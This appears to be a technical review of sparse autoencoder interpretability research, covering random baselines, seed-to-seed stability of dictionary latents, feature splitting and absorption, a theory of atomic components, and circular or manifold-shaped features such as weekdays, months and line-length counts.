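Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match ordinary SAEs and that the standard scores can't be used to establish that features are meaningful. "Match" is too strong for some of these results. In their own significance tests, the full SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing. With only three runs each, the tests may also have missed real differences.

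The editing scores at the other two layers are of little use for comparing the full SAEs with random baselines. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change Paris's location but leave every other fact intact, and the full SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53. The comparison is useful only at layer 12 of Gemma, where the full SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, the frozen encoder 0.14 above and the frozen decoder 0.05 above.

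### What the frozen SAEs still learn

All of these baselines use vectors from a trained language model, so none is entirely random. French and English text may already lie far apart in those vectors. The probing test picks the best of 73,728 random reading directions, some of which will separate the two languages fairly well by chance. The frozen-decoder results in the table also use random directions drawn to match the spread of real activation vectors, so these directions contain some information about the model before training starts. When the directions are instead drawn uniformly from all possible directions, explained variance at layer 12 falls from 0.57 to 0.43.

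The encoder matters most for probing and descriptions, because both depend only on when a latent is active. Chanin showed this with a published SAE for the same layer of Gemma by shuffling its writing directions among the latents. The probing and description scores hardly changed, but the score on a version of the editing test fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A frozen-decoder SAE still has a trained encoder, so doing well on probing doesn't show that random latents are as good as learned ones.

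The soft-frozen SAE can also learn a good deal about directions. Any direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can be written as

0.8·(start) + 0.6·(learned part)

where the learned part has length 1 and is at right angles to the start. The lengths work out because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The learned part can point towards a feature of the model, giving the latent a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

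Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent can reach a given feature's direction exactly is below one in 10^315. This is correct but doesn't rule out partial alignment or combinations of several latents. If five equally active latents have unrelated starts but the same learned part, their learned parts add up while their random parts mostly don't, so the sum has a similarity of 0.86 with the feature. An SAE with 160 active latents can represent some features this way, but the description would be less sparse and less readable than one latent per feature.

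The same paper varied how far the directions could move, for layer 12 of Gemma. The learned lengths below follow from the limits.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
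| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A learned part of only 0.31 closes about 60 percent of the gap in explained variance between frozen and unrestricted directions, and most of the gap in editing. So the soft-frozen SAE does well largely because it learns. Probing scores barely change whether the directions are frozen, soft-frozen or unrestricted, which supports the narrower conclusion that they can't be used to distinguish a good set of directions from a poor one. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

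Chanin cites their work and comes closest to replying to it, using a control SAE with almost no learning. Its reading and writing directions are random, and Chanin tunes only a single threshold, to match the original SAE's number of active latents. On Gemma, the control did worse than the trained SAE on all six tests. Description scores fell from 0.79 to 0.69, probing accuracy from 0.86 to 0.74 and the editing score from 0.70 to 0.29. Part of the fall in editing may occur because the random reconstruction damages the vector. Training an SAE therefore adds something that these tests can detect, but without the control, a probing accuracy of 0.74 would look respectable.

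Korznikov and colleagues' results from tracking an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training are harder to answer. After 5 percent of its training, the SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, but most of its writing directions were still close to their random starting values. If much of this randomness remains when training ends, two SAEs trained on the same model from different starting values should learn noticeably different dictionaries.

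## Whether there is one decomposition or many

If the directions in a dictionary are properties of the language model, SAEs with different random starting values should find largely the same ones. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version of this for SAEs that have the same training objective, see enough data and come close to the best possible solution, provided that solution is unique. When two runs with the same objective disagree, any of the other three conditions may have failed, but only a non-unique solution would mean that the vectors have several equally good decompositions.

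### Runs that differ only in the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text in the same order. They differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting values.

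To compare the dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one across the two dictionaries so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the reading directions and once on the writing directions. They counted a latent as shared if it was paired with the same latent both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

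A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.15. But directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so two "shared" latents can differ a good deal.

By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their latents. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight, and this share fell only slowly as they added SAEs.

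On average, latents found in more of the dictionaries had better descriptions, but some unmatched latents were also easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, although its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. So a latent with a clear meaning may not reappear in another dictionary, and any single dictionary misses some interpretable latents.

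The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. In their own experiments, both choices increased overlap, as did longer training, while allowing more active latents reduced it. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

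### Unstable latents in a stable space

Comparing two runs can't show whether a latent found in only one of them is slightly or extremely unreliable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose writing direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

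On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test is easier. It ignores reading directions and lets several latents match the same one.

Removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, which more often responded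 to phrases and broader meanings.

One possible cause of instability is that several features lie in the same small subspace, such as a plane. A few well-spread directions can rebuild any vector in that plane, and many different sets of directions would work, so two SAEs could learn the same plane without sharing any direction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial 32-dimensional vectors built from 80 unrestricted features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

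In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the space they occupied was similar from run to run. But that space was much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the directions really use, was around 60 percent of the 768 available. Sparse components in a space that large aren't necessarily ambiguous in the way that 20 features in a plane are. The explanation probably accounts for some of the instability, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it accounts for all of it.

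The share of unstable latents fell as training text increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but levelled off at about 8 percent. These latents are not essential for good reconstruction. A new dictionary built from the latents that reappeared most often across several runs, then trained briefly, reconstructed vectors almost as well as an ordinary one.

Reproducibility also distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, which average description scores often fail to do. When the same procedure was applied to a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable, though many still had high description scores. This is good evidence that the stable latents reflect something GPT-2 learned from next-token prediction.

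Stability does not prove that the components are the right ones, because a method can be stable for other reasons. On the same GPT-2 vectors, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had 81 percent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK SAEs. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but few of those directions have a clear meaning.

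### Training data and different models

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. "Same partner" means that matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave a latent the same partner, however low the similarity.

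| SAE type | Training vectors | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

With 25 million vectors, the reconstructions already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. So an SAE can appear fully trained by the usual measure while most of its directions are still changing.

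Having the same partner is weak evidence of a match. In one such pair, the latent from the small dataset responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The high agreement on partners may also result from how the SAEs were initialized. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values. Comparisons between layers of Gemma 2 have a similar problem, because Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed.

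Comparing different language models is harder because each has its own coordinates, so their directions can't be compared directly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead compared the spaces that each model's latents span as a whole. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, these spaces are similar even across models, which leaves open whether the individual latents correspond.

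Peng and colleagues compared individual latents from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, by correlating their activations on 89 million texts. Each model's dictionary has 131,072 latents. About 11,000 pairs, or 8 percent of a dictionary, had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000, or 21 percent, had a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for trade tariffs, telescopes and trigonometric half-angle identities, but the looser matches are only roughly the same. For example, the telescope pair has a correlation of 0.60, and its Nemotron latent also responds to microscopes.

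The two models have thousands of recognisably similar latents, but most latents in either dictionary have no close counterpart in the other. Some of the similarity must come from the texts themselves, since distinguishing topics such as trade and astronomy helps any model represent text well.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes differ in more systematic ways. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This feature splitting is a problem because larger dictionaries often lack the general latent.

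Absorption, as in the sport latent that is not active on tennis texts, is a less visible version of the same problem, because the general latent remains. Suppose a model has a direction *s* for words that start with L and a direction *n* for the word "lion", both of length 1 and at right angles. The vector for "lamp" is *s*, and the vector for "lion" is *s* + *n*. Two dictionaries can represent these words exactly:

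| Word | Dictionary with *s* and *n* | Dictionary with *s* and (*s* + *n*)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | 1 · *s* | 1 · *s* |
| lion | 1 · *s* + 1 · *n* | 1.41 · (*s* + *n*)/√2 |

The second dictionary is sparser, and its encoder can keep the first latent inactive on "lion" by taking the dot product with *s* − *n*, which gives 1 for "lamp" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "lion". A researcher who looked at texts that activate this latent would reasonably label it "starts with L" and might then wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "lion", when a different latent contains that information.

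A large dictionary can have separate latents for hundreds of common words like "lion", and the general latent might then respond only to rare words. *A is for Absorption* measured this effect, called absorption, for latents that detect a word's first letter in the Gemma Scope SAEs and found that it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

### The case against canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) generalized from differences like these in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of components canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no component breaks down into simpler ones). They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones are not atomic.

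Researchers tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so they added information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On texts where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE.

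Other latents made the reconstruction worse when added to the small dictionary, because they repeated information it already had. They had to replace existing latents instead. Some resembled several latents in the small dictionary at once, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

Leask and colleagues give a simple reason for such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one, so it is sparser even though its latents are less basic.

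To look for combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 writing directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction of a latent for rugby had parts for sports, Ireland and words starting with R. When a language model was given the descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick the latent from five options, it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

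These results show that many latents are not atomic, but they are weaker evidence that atomic components don't exist. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If so, the Einstein latent might mix an Einstein component with several general ones, just as the "lion" latent mixes *n* with *s*. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they did not test very large SAEs. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

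### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues assume the opposite, that there is a fixed set of components, which they call atoms, and ask what SAEs should then find. They postulate that the vector of every text exactly equals z1·a1 + z2·a2 + ... + zM·aM. The atoms a1, ..., aM are directions of length 1, the coefficients z1, ..., zM are never negative, and at most K of the coefficients are above zero for any text.

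The directions must also be distinct enough that different lists of coefficients give different vectors. If A is the matrix with the atoms as columns, the theory requires a fixed number γ above zero such that

|Av| ≥ γ|v|

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. The difference between two lists with K nonzero entries each is a list of this kind. If the lists are different, v is not zero, so Av is not zero either and the two vectors differ. (Finding the list for a given vector is the decoding problem from compressed sensing.)

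Their first theorem compares the atoms with any rival dictionary that has m directions, uses at most k of them at a time, represents every text exactly and meets the same condition on distinctness:

- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order.
- However large the rival is, k can't be smaller than K.
- If m is smaller than M, k must be at least 2K.

The theorem holds only if the texts are rich enough. For every set of K atoms, the coefficients of the texts that use only those atoms must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces. In the blue square example, if blue and square always had equal strength, every blue square would lie on one line, and one component, a "blue square" direction, would describe them all. If the two strengths vary freely, blue squares fill part of a plane, which no finite number of lines can cover, so the combined direction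 can't describe them all by itself.

The same idea explains why the atoms are unique. When K = 2, the texts that combine tennis and Djokovic fill part of a plane. Another dictionary that uses two directions at a time has only finitely many planes to cover it, so one of them must be the tennis–Djokovic plane. By the same argument, another must be the tennis–England plane. These two planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the other dictionary must also contain that direction.

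Real text can't satisfy the richness condition literally. Any finite number of vectors lies on a finite number of lines, so each set of K atoms would need infinitely many texts. With a million atoms and K = 50, there are more than 10^235 such sets, and most would combine topics that nobody has written about together. These missing combinations could make a rival dictionary possible. The theorem is best understood as describing an idealised language in which any K concepts can appear together in any proportions.

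A second result in the same paper shows that small dictionaries are even less efficient for almost all choices of atoms. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10 percent fewer directions than atoms would need more than 300 active components for some texts.

### Which atoms a small dictionary recovers

A real SAE has too few latents to include every atom, and it only approximates the vectors. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle covers this case. Let p_i be the probability that atom i is active on a text from the training data, and number the atoms from most to least common. Let

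T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + ... + p_M

be the total for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary with m latents then recovers atom i whenever

p_i ≥ C·T(m)

Here "recovers" means that some latent has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts. C depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or M.

The proof starts from a dictionary that contains only the m most common atoms. This dictionary makes errors only on texts with a rarer atom, so its average error is at most roughly proportional to T(m). Any dictionary that is nearly as good must also have an average error of about this size or less. If it couldn't represent atom i, it would make an error on most texts where that atom is active, which would add an amount proportional to p_i to its average error. So if p_i is much larger than T(m), the dictionary must be able to represent atom i.

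For example, suppose that the prevalence of atoms follows a power law with exponent α = 2, so that p_i is proportional to 1/i², and that the dictionary has m = 10,000 latents. Adding up 1/j² for all j above 10,000 gives about 1/10,000. The condition becomes

1/i² ≥ C/10,000

or i ≤ 100/√C. If C were 1, the theorem would guarantee the 100 most common atoms. If C were 4, it would guarantee 50. The paper does not give a value for C, so the result is only that the number is on the order of 100, up to constants. In general, the guaranteed number grows as m^(1−1/α), so doubling it in this example takes four times as many latents.

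This guarantee is weak, covering perhaps 1 percent of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations and think the bound could be improved. The guarantee also depends heavily on α. With α = 1.5, the number of latents it covers grows only as the cube root of m, which is about 22 for 10,000 latents, ignoring constant factors. The power-law result requires α above 1, and word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If concepts are distributed like words, the theorem guarantees very little.

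The proof also assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every text, that the SAE uses the same K, that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that the coefficients vary over their whole range.

When a specific atom such as tennis always occurs with a general one such as sport, the extended version of the theory determines when each atom is active but not its exact direction. If a_s is the sport direction and a_t the tennis direction, then for any λ,

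z_s·a_s + z_t·a_t = (z_s + λz_t)·a_s + z_t·(a_t − λa_s)

The right-hand side has the same number of components and gives the same vector, but its tennis direction is different. So even a perfect SAE could not determine how much of "sport" belongs in the direction for tennis.

Absorption corresponds to λ = −1, which gives the general latent a coefficient of 1 − 1 = 0 in the "lion" example. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the specific atom is sometimes stronger than the general one. Absorption would then make the general latent's coefficient negative, which the theory doesn't allow. The assumption is reasonable for concepts that come in degrees, but less convincing for facts that are either true or false, such as whether a word starts with a given letter.

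### Tests across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for the same two embedding models. Such models start out as language models or similar networks, which developers then train to produce similar vectors for related texts, such as a question and its answer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about next-token prediction, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

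If larger dictionaries recover more atoms without losing the common ones, many directions in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73 percent of the Gemini directions and 69 percent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, at a similarity cut-off of 0.7. The next table compares this with the effect of changing only the seed, for three sizes of Gemini dictionary.

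| Latents | Matched after a change of seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, almost half the directions disappear when only the seed changes, so the lower persistence at this size mostly reflects instability between runs. According to the theory, this happens because the dictionary can't reliably recover the less common latents. Consistent with this, in dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one at least 80 percent of the time. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require atoms, is that any method estimates common patterns more accurately than rare ones.

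The 0.7 cut-off also makes persistence easier to achieve. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms, such as (*s* + *n*)/√2, has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so it would count as a match for either atom although it is neither. Peng and colleagues also ran a useful check, matching latents by the texts that activate them. When they required a correlation of at least 0.7, 60 percent of the Gemini latents and 66 percent of the Nemotron latents persisted.

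The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero.

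This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because some of the pairs had no datasets in common. But the baseline is rather easy to beat, because when several principal components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into different directions. A comparison with SAEs trained on an untrained embedding model would be more informative, since structure in the text alone can produce latents that reappear.

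### General latents that disappear and return

The theory predicts that a general latent that disappears through feature splitting as a dictionary grows will return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues explain this using an example with an atom for pets and two more specific atoms for cats and dogs. Texts about cats have the vector pet + cat, and texts about dogs have pet + dog.

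| Latents available | Directions learned | Is one latent active on both kinds of text? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6 | Yes |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 | No |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog | Yes |

With one latent, the best choice is a mixture that is mostly "pet". With two, each latent combines "pet" with one of the animals, so no latent represents pets in general. With three, each atom can have its own latent. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures molecules.

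In this example, the dictionary with two latents already reconstructs the activations exactly, using only one latent per text. The third latent helps only if the amounts of "pet" and "cat" vary separately and the SAE can use two latents for these texts. Whether the general latent returns therefore depends on how many latents can be active at once as well as on how many there are.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern when they gave the Gemini model single English words. For each dictionary, they picked the latent that best detected words starting with "a" and counted how many words with each two-letter beginning activated it.

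| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents responded to most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" in place of the general latent. The general latent's direction had hardly changed and was still close to the direction for "a" in the largest dictionary, so a comparison of directions would have counted it as persistent. Comparing directions can therefore miss a large change in what a latent responds to.

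The first two dictionaries allowed 32 active latents and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the splitting and absorption other researchers found may be faults of particular SAEs rather than evidence that models lack a fixed set of components.

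But raising the number of active latents makes latents less consistent across dictionaries, and the theory does not clearly explain why. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80 in their GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of stable latents fell from 62 to 50 percent and the share of unstable ones rose from 5 to 12 percent. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds with more active latents. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, raising the number from 32 to 128 lowered the share of latents that persisted in every larger dictionary from 73 to 59 percent.

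One possible explanation is that these SAEs were allowed more active latents than there are atoms in a typical vector, so they used the extra ones for arbitrary directions. Too few active latents would then produce mixtures, too many would produce instability, and the best results would come from matching K, the true number of atoms in a vector. Nobody knows K for any language model, and it may well differ from one token to the next.

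## Structure that single directions do not capture

Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data included 20 features that all lay in one plane, and SAEs rarely found the same directions for them twice. A plane causes a different problem if the model uses all of it for one variable. A direction with a strength suits a property that can be absent or present to some degree, such as how much a text is about tennis. The time of year has no zero or maximum, because December leads back to January, so a single direction doesn't suit it.

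### Days and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searches for components that need more than one dimension. It calls a component irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible, because the horizontal coordinate nearly determines the vertical one and both are usually nonzero.

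Engels et al. (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups contained rings, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had rings for days and months.

To test whether models use these rings, the experimenters gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. The experimenters then fitted a plane in which the days form a circle, moved the model's activation vector from one day's position on the circle to another's, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much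 as replacing the whole vector did. The circle therefore contained nearly all the information about the day that later layers needed for this task. The plane from the SAE latents worked nearly as well as the fitted one.

The intervention changes which day the model starts from, but doesn't show how the model adds two days to it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition for such problems rather than rotating the circle. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the vector that holds the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and never gave a month. The sum had formed by layer 18, but the circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

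The model still uses circles to compute the sum, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The numbers 4 and 14 fall on the same point of the circle with period 10, and other circles help distinguish them. So the computation involves multidimensional components, but the month circle represents only its input and output.

It is unclear whether positions between neighbouring days on the ring mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this on three base models in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

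They also asked the model to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A step of the same size in a direction outside the ring's plane made the predicted hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. When they moved the vector around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, later layers changed little while the vector was near a day and quickly while it was between days.

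The weekday ring therefore looks more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. A sparse dictionary can describe that fairly well, with one latent per day and similar directions for neighbouring days. But weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as temperature or colour.

### Why text produces circles and trees

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often words appear near each other. They assume a symmetry in which how strongly two months co-occur in text depends only on the time between them, so January and March co-occur as strongly as June and August.

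Four seasons are enough to show the argument. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, ½ with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. A word-embedding model learns vectors whose dot products approximate these numbers. Subtracting the average vector lowers every dot product by ½, to ½, 0 and −½. The following points have exactly those dot products:

winter (0.71, 0), spring (0, 0.71), summer (−0.71, 0), autumn (0, −0.71)

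They lie on a circle in seasonal order, even though the only structure in the similarities was a pattern that repeats from one season to the next.

For the months, the same symmetry gives pairs of coordinates

a_n·cos(2πnt/12) and a_n·sin(2πnt/12)

where t is the number of the month and n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If similarity falls off exponentially with time, a_n² is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ sets how slowly it falls. With σ = 1, the first pair has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. The first pair therefore draws the circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples instead.

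The predicted curves closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of language models. The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, because other words still carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the evidence for next-token prediction is that the predicted curves match the shape of the language models' internal vectors. Correlations between words also let related words reinforce each other's readings in Prieto and colleagues' compressed networks.

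*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies a similar argument to categories such as organism, animal and bird. Words tend to co-occur more when they are closer in the tree of WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others. In a curve fitted to organisms, the association falls by about 70 percent with each step through the tree. If the association depends only on the number of steps, the main axes of the word vectors separate broad branches first. One axis gives animals positive values and plants negative ones, and later axes separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec and, approximately, in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

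The hierarchy is linear, but it isn't obviously sparse. Every organism has a value on the animal–plant axis, and a latent that can't be negative can represent only one end of it. The axes that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees are equally strong in the idealised case, so any rotation of these two axes fits equally well. A dictionary with latents for "animal" and "bird" could still describe the same vectors, but the statistics alone aren't enough to identify it.

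### How latents tile a circle

Suppose the twelve months lie exactly on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover the circle. The table shows how dictionaries of different sizes would represent February.

| Latents | Placed at | Representation of February | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
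| 3 | January, May, September | 1.15 January + 0.58 May | 1.73 |
| 4 | January, April, July, October | 0.87 January + 0.50 April | 1.37 |
| 6 | Every second month | 0.58 January + 0.58 March | 1.15 |
| 12 | Every month | 1.00 February | 1.00 |

All four dictionaries reconstruct February exactly, but larger ones do it with less activation, and the last needs only one latent. The training objective therefore favours tiling, in which many latents each cover a short arc. Someone who inspected the twelve latents separately would find twelve good month detectors and no sign that they form a ring.

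The six-latent dictionary could equally well have had its latents at February, April and the other even-numbered months. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this freedom in placement explains some of the disagreement between SAEs. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle.

They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold, with about as many latents as the manifold's surrounding space has dimensions. In shattering, different latents cover separate pieces of the manifold. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold. To see when each occurs, they built artificial 128-dimensional vectors from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained SAEs with 512 latents on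 them. Capture was best with about four latents active. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more they were diluted.

In a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, they recorded the vectors at layer 19 while varying one quantity in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Other tests covered ages, years, days, colours and places. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

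None of the SAE types achieved compact capture on average. Allowing more latents for a manifold kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. On the years manifold, some latents responded to a particular last digit and others to a particular decade. Each latent is easy to describe, but identifying the year requires combining them.

These results show that a dictionary can give accurate reconstructions even when it breaks one variable into many pieces. The sentences differ in only one quantity, which makes smooth curves easy to find, so the results don't measure how much of the variation in ordinary text has this form.

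### A curve for counting characters

The most detailed example of a model computing with such a curve comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Much text on the internet is formatted this way, so the next token is sometimes a line break. When given prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks reliably at every width by the third line.

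The average vectors for each character count in the current line, from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve with 95 percent of its variance in six dimensions. A single direction therefore does not capture the full structure, even though a linear probe after layer 1 could predict the count with an R² (share of variation explained) of 0.985.

In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, ten latents covered the curve. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. A reconstruction from these ten alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks at the latents' directions.

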